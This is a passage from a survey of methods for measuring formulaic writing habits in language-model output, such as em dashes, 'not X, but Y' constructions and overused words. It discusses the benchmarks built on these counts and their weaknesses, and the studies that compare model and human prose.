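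Parsing helps less when a pattern spans two sentences, as in "It wasn't a house. It was a warning." Parsers normally analyse one sentence at a time, so someone still has to write a rule that connects the two.

The main advantage of using a formal grammar to count sentence patterns is that researchers don't need to know in advance which patterns to look for. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) and its successor, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), used a detailed grammar of English that gives every construction a named type, then compared how often each type occurred in news written by people and by models. The 2026 study found that people used a wider variety of constructions than any of the models, old or new. Human-written news also had more clauses that attribute a claim to somebody, such as "Critics said".

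The 2025 study found that human journalists differed more from one another than a journalist and a model did, so the models wrote like an average author. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) similarly found that when models tried to reproduce text from a particular domain, their sentences varied less in complexity than human ones, with fewer extreme cases. These results suggest that models' grammar is distinctive for its narrow range, which a count of any one construction would not reveal.

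The evidence on individual constructions is less consistent. GPT-4o overused present participial clauses in the mix of genres that Reinhart and colleagues studied, but the 2025 news study did not confirm that participial modifiers are typical of models.

### Part-of-speech templates

Shaib, Elazar, Li and Wallace proposed a simpler method in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024). A program labels each word with one of 36 parts of speech, then counts sequences of four to eight labels. For example, "a quiet sense of dread" and "a strange mix of hope" both become determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, noun. A sequence is a template if it recurs at least a set number of times, which depends on the size of the sample. In a collection of film reviews, the researchers kept the 100 most common templates, the rarest of which occurred four times.

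According to *Domain Regeneration*, the 2024 study found that several models wrote more uniformly than people by this measure. But most common templates are ordinary English. For example, "a large cup of coffee" fits the one above. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) found that 15 of the 50 most common templates in model responses were less frequent in the human paragraphs it used for comparison. Those 15 included clichés and redundant explanations, which professional writers often edited heavily. The other 35 are apparently of little use for identifying models' writing habits.

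Templates are also a poor way to count "not X but Y". "Not a house but a warning" has the same labels as "always a teacher and a friend", and adding one adjective to either half changes the sequence. Templates are more useful for discovering patterns nobody has thought to search for.

### Em dashes

*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) identifies the em dash by its character code, U+2014. Counting that one character is simple, but it can miss dashes that people write in other ways. Most keyboards have no em dash key, so writers type one hyphen with spaces around it, or two hyphens that a word processor may or may not convert. Many British publishers use the shorter en dash with a space on each side, so a novel in that style could be full of dashes and contain no U+2014.

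File formats add further errors. Writers using the typesetting system LaTeX type an em dash as three hyphens, which become a dash only in the finished PDF. Zamaraeva and colleagues took their 2019 text from PDFs and much of their 2026 text from LaTeX files. A search for the em dash character (U+2014) could therefore find the dashes in the 2019 text but miss many in the 2026 text, although counts of "rather than" would be unaffected.

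Models often format answers in Markdown, where a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet point and three hyphens on their own line make a horizontal rule. A program that counts every group of hyphens will include these. Chat interfaces can also convert or remove characters, so a program that counts text copied from the screen may miss some. It is safer to save the model's raw output, count each form of dash separately, and exclude bullets, rules, hyphenated words and number ranges such as 1914–18.

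How often people use em dashes depends on genre, because editing and typing habits differ. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* reports 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words for web pages in early 2023. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) measured 140 per 10,000 in long essays by GPT-4.1, 24 times as many. But web pages include product listings and forum posts, and the ratio would probably be much smaller if GPT-4.1's essays were compared with published essays.

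One solution is to compare a genre with its own past. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* does this for medical preprints and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) for press releases from members of the US Congress, and both report a rise in em dash use. A software change could also cause a rise, such as an office switching to a program that automatically converts double hyphens to em dashes.

Pew found that em dashes on the web fell to 4.6 per 10,000 words in the second half of 2024, then rose to 11.2 in early 2026. Over the same period, "negative parallelism", the "not X, but Y" family of sentence patterns, rose only from 2.1 to 2.4. The em dash is therefore a poor proxy for negative parallelism, even though readers associate both with language models.

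## Benchmarks that combine tics into one score

A composite score is meant to show which of two models is more formulaic overall. Counting one tic can't show this, because one model may overuse em dashes while the other overuses "not X, but Y". To build the score, a designer chooses a set of prompts, collects each model's responses, counts matches against lists and patterns, weights each kind of match, and adds the results into one number per model. The choice of prompts, lists, patterns, or weights can change which model ranks as more formulaic.

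### EQ-Bench's Slop Score

EQ-Bench is a group of public leaderboards by Sam Paech, first author of *Antislop*. Its Slop Score covers creative writing and essays. According to *Output-Space Search* (2026), which uses the score as an automatic measure of stereotyped writing, words from a fixed list count for 60% of the score, contrasts of the form "not X, but Y" for 25%, and trigrams from another fixed list for 15%. A program finds the contrasts by searching with regular expressions, then checking the parts of speech in each match.

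The weights mean little until the three counts are on a common scale. A third-party tool, skills.sh's *slop-score* (2026), reports the same three components and appears to follow the same method. It counts words and trigrams per 1,000 words but contrasts per 1,000 characters, which is only about 160 words. Suppose a story of 2,000 words and 12,000 characters contains 30 listed words, three contrasts and one listed trigram (all made-up counts). Applying the weights directly to the rates gives

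$$0.6\times15+0.25\times0.25+0.15\times0.5\approx9.14$$

and the listed words supply 9 of those points. Contrasts, which are supposed to count for a quarter of the score, supply less than 1% of it.

One simple remedy is to choose a rate for each component that will count as 100. If $r_k$ is the measured rate, $m_k$ the rate that counts as 100 and $w_k$ the weight, the score is

$$S=\sum_k w_k\times100\times\frac{r_k}{m_k}$$

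The table applies this to the same story. The rates that count as 100 are also made up, so the result is not on EQ-Bench's actual scale.

| Component | Rate in the story | Rate that counts as 100 | Scaled value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed words | 15 per 1,000 words | 50 | 30 | 60% | 18.0 |
| Contrasts | 0.25 per 1,000 characters | 1 | 25 | 25% | 6.25 |
| Listed trigrams | 0.5 per 1,000 words | 1 | 50 | 15% | 7.5 |
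| Total | | | | | 31.75 |

The tool on skills.sh seems to rescale its counts in a similar way. Its sample output has 3.31 listed words per 1,000, no listed trigrams and 0.29 contrasts per 1,000 characters. Applying only the weights to those rates would give about 2.1, but the sample score is 6.26.

Scaling also determines how much a single use adds to the score. In the worked example, each listed word adds 0.6 points and the one trigram adds 7.5, so a trigram counts as much as 12 or 13 listed words even though trigrams have the smallest weight.

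For reference, skills.sh gives a human score of about 10. People use the listed words too, so a model that scores zero uses them less than people do. The tool's documentation describes lower scores as more human-like, but that can only be true down to about 10.

### NC-Bench's AI-isms

NC-Bench, another set of public leaderboards, measures tics as one part of creative writing. Its scores run in the opposite direction, so a higher percentage is better. NC-Bench's *Bad Writing Habits* describes a test that checks for AI-typical words, adverbs and names. The test also checks for faults that writing teachers complained about long before language models existed, such as clichés, purple prose, weak dialogue tags and overuse of the passive voice.

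As of 1 June 2026, NC-Bench's *AI-isms* ranked 118 models on the tic category. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite came first with 93.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 92.1% and GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode with 91.6%. The best Claude model, Sonnet 4.6 in reasoning mode, was 12th with 88.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 63rd with 80.7%, and GPT-4.1 Nano was last with 68.5%. The ranking is already dated because it omits the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September.

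These percentages do not measure the share of text that is clean. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o Mini scored 70.5% in the June category ranking but 0.8% on a narrower NC-Bench page, *AI-ism word frequency*, in a copy from 21 February 2026. The category probably averages the word test with easier ones, which would shrink the differences between models' scores.

Three models have both an NC-Bench score and a reference value from skills.sh. The skills.sh values date from early 2026, and the ranges for GPT-4o cover two versions of the model at two temperatures.

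| Model | skills.sh (lower is better) | NC-Bench AI-isms, June | NC-Bench word frequency, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 20 | 84.7% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | upper 40s | 71.5–72.9% | 2.9–8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | upper 70s | 73.2% | 12.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is well ahead in all three columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash looks far worse than GPT-4o on skills.sh but slightly better on NC-Bench. The June gap on NC-Bench is too small to mean much, because the four GPT-4o entries differ by 1.4 points, which is enough to separate 44th place from 57th in the middle of the ranking. The 30-point gap on skills.sh is harder to dismiss. It could come from Gemini's use of contrasts or trigrams, which a word list would miss, or from differences between the lists.

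A good place in a tic ranking is also weak evidence of a model's other abilities. Rocinante 12B, a small model, ranks 50th for AI-isms, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 63rd. Yet on NC-Bench's overall score, Gemini ranks second of the 118 models and Rocinante ranks last.

### Prompts, weights and length

The choice of prompts alone can change how models rank. NC-Bench's February page covers 18 writing scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average of the 80 models in one scenario, at 84.9%, but came 19th in another, at 38.3%.

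NC-Bench has some scenarios under the heading "Detailed Writing Rules" and labels the whole test as both rule following and creative writing. If a prompt tells the model which habits to avoid, the score partly measures how well the model follows instructions. A model with strong default habits could then score well, though most users never give it such rules. Wu and colleagues recommend testing a model's default output separately from its response to style instructions.

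Small changes in weighting can matter just as much when two models have different tics. The next table uses invented values already on a 0–100 scale. Model A uses fewer listed words, and Model B uses fewer contrasts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed words | 30 | 45 |
| Contrasts | 60 | 20 |
| Listed trigrams | 30 | 30 |
| Score with weights of 60%, 25% and 15% | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| Score with weights of 62%, 23% and 15% | 36.9 | 37.0 |
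| Score with equal weights | 40.0 | 31.7 |

Moving two percentage points of weight from contrasts to words reverses the order. The weights express a judgement about how much each kind of tic bothers readers, and justifying one set over another would require data on readers' reactions. Without such data, a designer can at least recalculate the ranking under several plausible sets of weights and treat models that change places as tied.

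A ranking can also include factors unrelated to prose. On NC-Bench's February page, Claude Opus 4 ranks 62nd with a score of 54.8%, one place below Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 10.1%. By score alone, Opus 4 would tie for 13th. The page lists cost, time and stability beside the scores, and Opus 4 was by far the most expensive model, so the ranking apparently depends on at least some of these factors too.

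Scores based on rates, such as Slop Score, don't automatically penalize longer responses, but they are unreliable for short ones. If the story in the worked example had been half as long, its single trigram would have added 15 points instead of 7.5. Scores for individual outputs on NC-Bench also vary widely. In one scenario, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The 100 could come from a very short output, which has few chances to include a listed word. An average over many prompts is much more reliable than a score for one text, but the skills.sh tool gives only the latter.

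### Lists that age

A fixed list covers only the tics people had noticed when they compiled it. *SlopBench* (2026) uses such a list. Its program looks for 17 classes of marker, including "delve", nouns like "tapestry", groups of three, "not X, but Y", and email formulas such as "circle back" and "do not hesitate". It compares each model's rate with the rate in a human corpus. Two of the classes covered dashes, so the benchmark drops one to avoid counting the same habit twice.

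For six markers, including three of the best known, the median model scored zero in every kind of writing where the benchmark scores them. Almost all the other median scores were at the maximum, so the typical model's composite score is roughly a count of the markers at the maximum. *SlopBench* recommends removing markers that never separate models from human writing and reporting the em dash separately, because it has the largest gap between models and people, and the age of the human corpus could account for some of that gap.

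"Not X, but Y" is one of the six classes at zero, although it makes up a quarter of Slop Score. Newer models may have stopped using the pattern, and if so, that quarter of the score no longer distinguishes them much. Or *SlopBench*'s matcher may miss the forms that current models use most.

An old list can also make progress look greater than it is. The top 40 models in NC-Bench's June ranking all date from 2025 or 2026, while the bottom 20 include the 2024 models GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models may well have fewer tics, but a list compiled mainly from the output of 2024 models would produce much the same order even if newer models had just as many tics, but different ones.

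The same bias affects comparisons between models of the same age. Suppose two models each have 100 overused phrases and use all of them equally often. If a list compiled mostly from the first model's output contains 60 of its phrases and 20 of the second's, the first model will score three times as badly. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing any list on models and genres other than those it came from. They add that English lists transfer poorly to Chinese.

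Paech and colleagues avoid this problem by profiling each model separately against human text. This works well for finding what to suppress in one model, but makes ranking harder because each model is scored against a different list. If the lists all have the same number of phrases, a model whose tics are spread over many phrases will look better than one whose tics are concentrated in a few.

Developers also borrow lists from each other's tools. *Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026) describes a linter, a program that flags faults in a text by fixed rules. Its word lists and patterns draw on a rubric that another developer wrote as a prompt for model judges. When two tools share a source, high tic scores from both are weaker evidence that a model is full of tics than high scores from two independent tools would be.

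### Writing to the list

Developers can see from a public list exactly which words to avoid. The essay *on slop* gives a small example of how easily a writer can satisfy such a list. Its author revised a paragraph using a panel of model critics, each looking for one kind of faulty thinking, and a program that checks for a fixed list of tells. *on slop* reports that the slop score is usually at or near zero after six rounds. The author concedes that the check is still "hackable" and included the critics because a list can't judge the thinking.

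A developer who trained a model against a public list could get a similar result with much less improvement in its prose. Suppose a model uses 20 overused words per 1,000, and ten of them are on the list. If training removes those ten, but the model starts using five new ones that aren't on any list, the score for listed words falls to zero, while the total number of overused words falls only to 15 per 1,000.

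Keeping part of the list private would make this harder, and comparing scores on the public and private parts would help reveal it. The skills.sh tool has a different, partial safeguard. It reports the text's most over-represented words and phrases alongside the score, which gives readers some chance of noticing a new tic.

### The Verbal Tic Index

The Verbal Tic Index, another composite, comes from an April 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper, in which they reported 160,000 responses from eight models and ratings from 120 people. The version dated 1 October 2026 is a critical review. Wu and colleagues state that they collected no new model responses or participant sample for the review, and that all its empirical figures come from the studies and disclosures it cites. They describe their proposals as a measurement protocol "rather than a validated composite index", and they give the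 eight developers' models no common score.

The October statement is about the review, so it doesn't explain what happened to the responses and ratings reported in April. But Wu and colleagues no longer rely on those responses and ratings, and nobody should cite the April scores as findings about any model.

They recommend separate figures for each language and task instead of a composite score. These would cover how often a pattern appears, how often it is unneeded, how much a response repeats itself, how long the response is, how much relevant content it contains and whether the model agrees with users when it should. They also want every result to include the exact model version and the time of the test. In September, for example, Xiaomi replaced the model behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after launch to reduce repeated tool calls, so a leaderboard that tested MiMo before and after the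 change would have scored two different models under the same name.

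## How tics differ between models and versions

An update can change which phrases a model overuses, so a list of tics compiled from one model may fit the next poorly. Models share many clichés, but each model family uses them at different rates and has others of its own.

### Shared clichés and family fingerprints

Paech and colleagues compared the fingerprints of 67 models' creative writing. "Flickered" was among the 120 most over-represented words for 66 of the models (98.5%), "flicker" for 63 (94.0%) and "flickering" for 62 (92.5%). The most widely shared trigram was "voice barely whisper", which is "her voice barely a whisper" with the stop words removed. It was on the trigram lists of 46 models (68.7%).

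The trigrams are better evidence of shared tics than the single words. The word lists also include "nodded", "grinned" and "whispered", which human novelists would appear to overuse too when compared with wordfreq's mix of genres. The trigram baseline contains a lot of fiction, so genre explains less of the overlap.

The same phrase may rank second on one model's list of overused phrases and fortieth on another's. Paech and colleagues used these differences in rank to measure the distance between every pair of models, then grouped the closest ones. Models from the same family tended to be grouped together.

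Models can favor different words when they write about the same subject. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared hundreds of short texts about diabetes by older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", while Gemini did the reverse. "High blood sugar" appeared 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's.

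### Telling five chatbots apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how distinctive models are without choosing any phrases in advance. They collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained a classifier on 10,000 from each, and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

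They then altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations by another model | 91.8% |
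| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

The result for shuffled words shows that vocabulary alone is enough to identify the source of most responses. But accuracy was also above 90% after paraphrasing and translation, which change most of the wording. The chatbots' responses must therefore also differ in content and presentation, so a model that lost all its stock phrases could still be recognisable. These figures don't show that a classifier trained on ordinary responses would recognise a paraphrased one, because each classifier was trained on thousands of texts altered in the same way as those it was tested on.

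A habit can distinguish one model from others without being a tic. Sun and colleagues had no human baseline, and some of the differences they found would probably not bother readers, such as Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chatbots. Other differences are more familiar, such as ChatGPT's frequent use of "certainly" and "overall". The first token of a response was enough to identify the chatbot about half the time.

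All five models date from 2024, so their particular phrases are history.

### Where the habits enter

A model can acquire another's habits by training on its output. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% before. Guessing would score 50%. When they fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. These results are strong evidence because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. Such training could explain why different companies' models share clichés, if those companies train on text from the same models.

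In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024. They worked down from the largest increases until they had 50 words whose rise had no obvious cause. They then had GPT-3.5 write abstracts from summaries of 10,000 papers and kept the words it used significantly more than the original abstracts did. This left 21 "focal words", including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Use of "mash" had risen tenfold, but it was dropped at this step because ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

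The focal words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in GPT-3.5's output, so the model probably wasn't just reproducing its training data. The words also weren't especially common in any national variety of English. This is only weak evidence against the theory about Nigerian annotators, because most of the national corpora had about a million words, too few to measure a rare word like "delve" well.

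Juzek and Ward then measured how well Llama 2 predicted the abstracts, using a per-word score that is higher for less expected text. With the base model, human and generated abstracts scored almost the same, at 1.616 and 1.633. With the tuned model, they scored 1.051 and 0.886, so tuning had made text like ChatGPT's more predictable. This suggests that fine-tuning or preference training contributes to the overuse of the focal words, though the difference could come from other features of the abstracts. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that opened with "delve".

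In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and all but one of these were also overused relative to the human originals. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words. "Nuanced" rose proportionally more, from 0.6 to 51.4, but the 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences. "Radar" and "theanine" were also in the top 20, so some of the words probably reflect the topics of a few abstracts.

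For the new rater experiment, Juzek and Ward generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words. They then selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of the words that tuning had made more common. The 400 participants were recruited from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is widely used, to resemble the annotators that AI companies often hire. After excluding nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time (*p* < 0.01).

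That is roughly 2,116 choices to 1,923. Whether so slight a preference could produce a large tic depends on how strongly training amplifies it. In the idealised theory behind DPO, if raters prefer text A to text B with probability *p*, the tuned model's odds of producing A instead of B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and β is a setting that limits how far training can move it. With *p* = 0.524 and β = 0.1, a common value, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6. With β = 0.02, they rise by a factor of about 120. A slight preference can therefore have a large effect, but only if training is permissive or many comparisons favour the same words. The pairs in this experiment were also chosen to differ as much as possible, so the preference in ordinary comparisons would probably be weaker.

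The evidence that preference training contributes to tics is suggestive but not conclusive. Llama's tuned version went through several kinds of training that its base version did not, and the raters may have been responding to something other than the overused words in the abstracts that contained more of them. Peng and colleagues' finding that the Mandarin "not X, but Y" rose again after DPO better isolates the effect of preference training, but it covers only two model families. A direct test would train two copies of a model on preference data that differs only in how often answers with more of the overused words win.

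Other explanations have even less evidence. In FIU News' *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (2026), the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal suggests that developers give extra weight to text by celebrated writers, who use em dashes heavily. He offers no measurements. If he is right, base models should overuse the em dash too.

### The Economist's rewritten articles

In July 2026, The Economist published a comparison of newer models, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *How to spot AI writing*. Its journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of Economist articles and had them write versions without searching the web. The human and generated articles came to 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking the magazine's habits for those of human writers in general, the journalists also compared the generated articles with journalism from CNN, the New York Times and the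 Washington Post, and with excerpts from popular novels published between 1950 and 2022.

They found that the models no longer used "delve" and used "tapestry" less than before. Instead, the models overused other long words, such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", as well as rare words and scientific terms such as "parameter". They also overused nominalisations, as GPT-4o did in Reinhart and colleagues' study. ChatGPT and Claude used "not X but Y", "not only but also" and groups of three more than the other models or people did. Only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, while ChatGPT used markedly fewer.

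Some of these differences may come from the task. The summaries were themselves generated, so the models could have copied some vocabulary from them. A model working from a summary also has no interviews to quote, which the article gives as one reason for the lack of punctuation.

The article concludes that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update, but gives no figures for earlier versions. Graphite's study, which compares several versions from each company, supports the conclusion for Claude but not for GPT.

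### Graphite's count of "tells"

Graphite's *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), every model received the same fixed prompt, with no instruction to imitate people or avoid known tics. An October update (Graphite, 2026) added Claude Opus 5.5 and used 9,974 of the topics. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells services related to search and AI answers, but it has published its articles and data.

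A "tell" is a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a frame with a gap in it, such as "why _ matters". It must occur at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones and meet minimum frequency requirements.

Graphite's page gives a total of "nearly 13,000" expressions for the whole study of nine models, which Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* reports as 13,000. The page's description gives more than 7,000, but that figure covers only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both figures come from Druck. Each expression apparently counts once, however many models overuse it, because the separate counts for three Claude models and two GPT models already add up to more than 16,000.

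The 13,000 tells represent far fewer separate habits. "This matters", "why _ matters" and "matters because" can each count as a tell, although an editor would probably call them one tic. The threshold also treats an expression used at twice the human rate the same as "this matters", which Opus 5.5 uses at 116 times the human rate.

Another problem is that each model is one writer, while the human articles come from many, an imbalance Rudnicka also noticed when comparing ChatGPT's essays with people's. A columnist who wrote 10,000 articles would also use many expressions at more than twice the average rate, so a count of tells partly measures how much any single writer differs from the average.

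Druck found that 65% of tells were unique to one model family. Astra used corrections, a group of phrases that includes "rather than" and "not simply", 12 times as often as people did. Opus 5 used "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people did, and Gemini tended to use formal transitions such as "furthermore". So model families still had distinct habits in 2026, as Sun and colleagues had found for 2024 models.

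### Whether the total is falling

Graphite's results differ between the two companies' latest versions. The divergence in this table measures how much a model's use of single words differs from that in the human articles. According to Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance Chooi used.

| Model | Tells | Divergence from human word use |
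|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,666 | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,548 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | slightly fewer than Astra | 0.101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 3,700 | 0.109 |

Claude's count of tells has fallen by about a third since Opus 4, which had 3,746, although the drop between the two latest versions was only 4%. The decline does not extend to GPT, whose count rose slightly between Sol and Astra and whose vocabulary moved further from that of the human articles.

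The GPT total stayed stable, but many of the individual tells changed. Only 45% of the tells found in either Sol or Astra occur in both. If each model has about 3,700 tells, they share roughly 2,300 and each has another 1,400 of its own, so a list made for Sol would miss more than a third of Astra's. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

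The best-known tics have declined more consistently. Druck tracked 11 of them and found that their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. Measuring only these tics would therefore show GPT improving, even though its overall vocabulary became less human.

### Claude's em dashes

The Economist found that Claude used more em dashes than people. Druck found that Opus 5 used them about as often as people, and Graphite found that Opus 5.5 hardly used them at all. The model version explains at least part of the difference. In Graphite's articles, the rate fell from 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5. The Economist's study doesn't name the versions it tested, but it came out two months before Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September.

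Whether a model's em dash rate seems high also depends on the human baseline. The Russian business site Инк reports that Opus 5.5's rate is less than 1% of the human rate, which means that Graphite's human writers used more than 1.5 em dashes per 1,000 words. Pew Research Center found only about 0.58 on web pages in early 2023. Opus 5's rate is five times that of Pew's pages but ordinary compared with Graphite's articles. Older results vary in the same way. GPT-4.1's essays had 24 times as many em dashes as Pew's pages, but a count by the independent researcher Freeburg, cited by McGill University, found only 3.28 times the human rate in essays.

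The kind of text also makes a large difference, even for one model. Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports figures from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. In those answers, Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, five times its rate in Graphite's articles. Opus 5.5 used 0.8, which is 95% fewer but still slightly above Pew's figure for web pages in early 2023. Arena compared answers from August and September, so users may have asked the two models different things, though this could hardly explain such a large drop.

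Dash counts can also mislead because models write dashes differently. The blog post *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from* reports small samples in which GPT-5 nearly always wrote em dashes without spaces and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always put spaces around them. Gemini 2.5 Flash used only en dashes, so a search for the em dash character would have found nothing.

### Developers' claims

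Anthropic says Opus 5.5 communicates more naturally than its earlier models, according to Punto Informatico. The independent counts partly support this. Opus 5.5 uses fewer em dashes, and its vocabulary is closer to that of Graphite's human articles. Arena also found shorter sentences and 73% fewer semicolons, though the average answer grew from 453 to 481 words.

Anthropic's guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.1, another of its models, also names a habit that is harder to count, "mannered prose", which means using metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements. Graphite scored this habit from 0 to 100 on 1,000 topics. Franzen reports that Opus 5 scored 16.75, Opus 5.5 scored 10.57, Astra scored 7.91 and the human articles scored 6.65. Claude Opus 5 assigned the scores, so they depend on its judgement of its own prose and its successor's.

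But the 4% fall in tells is much smaller than these improvements, and some phrases became more common. Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did, and "is genuinely" one twenty-sixth as often. Druck told Franzen he suspects that developers test for well-known tics and try to remove them, but he called this a guess. Graphite's data can show that a habit disappeared, but not whether Anthropic tried to remove it.

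According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI promised that the GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna would write more clearly, with less jargon and fewer odd turns of phrase. Graphite's comparison can't confirm or refute this, because it covers GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also published an explanation of why GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 overused "goblins". Druck cites this overuse as an example of a tic that training produced unintentionally.

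## Whether human and model judges can score formulaic prose

A program can't count mannered prose, so Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score it. Deciding whether a phrase is needed also takes judgement, so a measure of unneeded phrases can't be more accurate than the people or models judging them.

### Unneeded uses

Wu and colleagues measure unneeded uses with *U*, which they call contextually unwarranted incidence. *U* can rank models differently from a plain count. Suppose Model A uses "not X, but Y" in 40 of 100 responses, and 10 of those contain an unneeded use. Model B uses it in 20 of 100 responses, and 15 of those contain an unneeded use. A's incidence is twice B's (0.40 against 0.20), but B has the higher *U* (0.15 against 0.10).

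That ranking holds only if the annotators are accurate. If an annotator overlooks 30% of the responses with an unneeded use and objects to 20% of those where every use is needed, A's count becomes 7 + 6 = 13 and B's becomes 10.5 + 1 = 11.5, so A now looks worse. Wrongly objecting to acceptable responses raises A's count more because A has 30 of them and B has only five. Wu and colleagues want annotators to see examples of appropriate use as well as errors. They also want studies to report how often annotators agreed and which cases stayed unresolved.

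### Faults that professional writers mark

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 18 professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by three 2024 models. They made 8,035 edits and assigned each to one of seven categories. The researchers had developed the categories from a pilot in which eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words.

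Clichés accounted for 17% of the edits, or about 1.3 per paragraph, even though the prompt had told the models to avoid them. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20% and unnecessary exposition for 18%. The writers also rated each paragraph from 1 to 10. Higher-rated paragraphs had fewer edits for clichés and awkward wording, but about as many for unnecessary exposition. This suggests that writers associate clichés with bad prose, although the same person rated and edited each paragraph.

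Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, while the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. On average, 57% of the text one writer marked overlapped with what another marked. All three objected to a description of numbers glaring at the narrator "like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. One writer's count of clichés is therefore less reliable than their judgment of which passages need work.

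In a later test, writers generally preferred paragraphs edited by another writer to the unedited originals, so the edits did not just suit the editor's own taste. But the writers edited only generated paragraphs, so nobody knows how many clichés they would have marked in the human paragraphs that the prompts came from.

### Agreement about slop

Shaib and colleagues collected judgments of whole texts and of particular faults. They sorted the definitions from their 19 experts into seven codes. Nine experts mentioned irrelevance and seven mentioned repetition, but only two mentioned formulaic templates.

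Five professional copy-editors tried out the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries, then discussed their disagreements. Three of them then annotated 71 articles and 41 answers each, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three annotated. For each text, they decided whether it was slop as a whole, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned each passage one or more codes.

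The annotators agreed fairly well on which passages were faulty. Their highlights overlapped by 64% to 80%, depending on the pair. This measure is somewhat generous, because it counts a text that neither annotator highlighted as perfect agreement.

The copy-editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs. On average, they called 36% of the texts slop. Two people who each applied the label to 36% of texts at random would agree on 54%, and the copy-editors agreed about that often. Shaib and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that is less sensitive to how rare a label is. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 for the verdicts, and the table gives it for each code.

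| Code | Typical fault | Agreement (AC1) | Where it best predicted a verdict of slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | 0.75 | Answers |
| Bias | One-sided, or lacking a needed point of view | 0.73 | News |
| Density | Many words with little information | 0.55 | News |
| Coherence | Disjointed sentences or argument | 0.51 | News |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the task | 0.24 | News |
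| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or ill-suited language | 0.24 | News |
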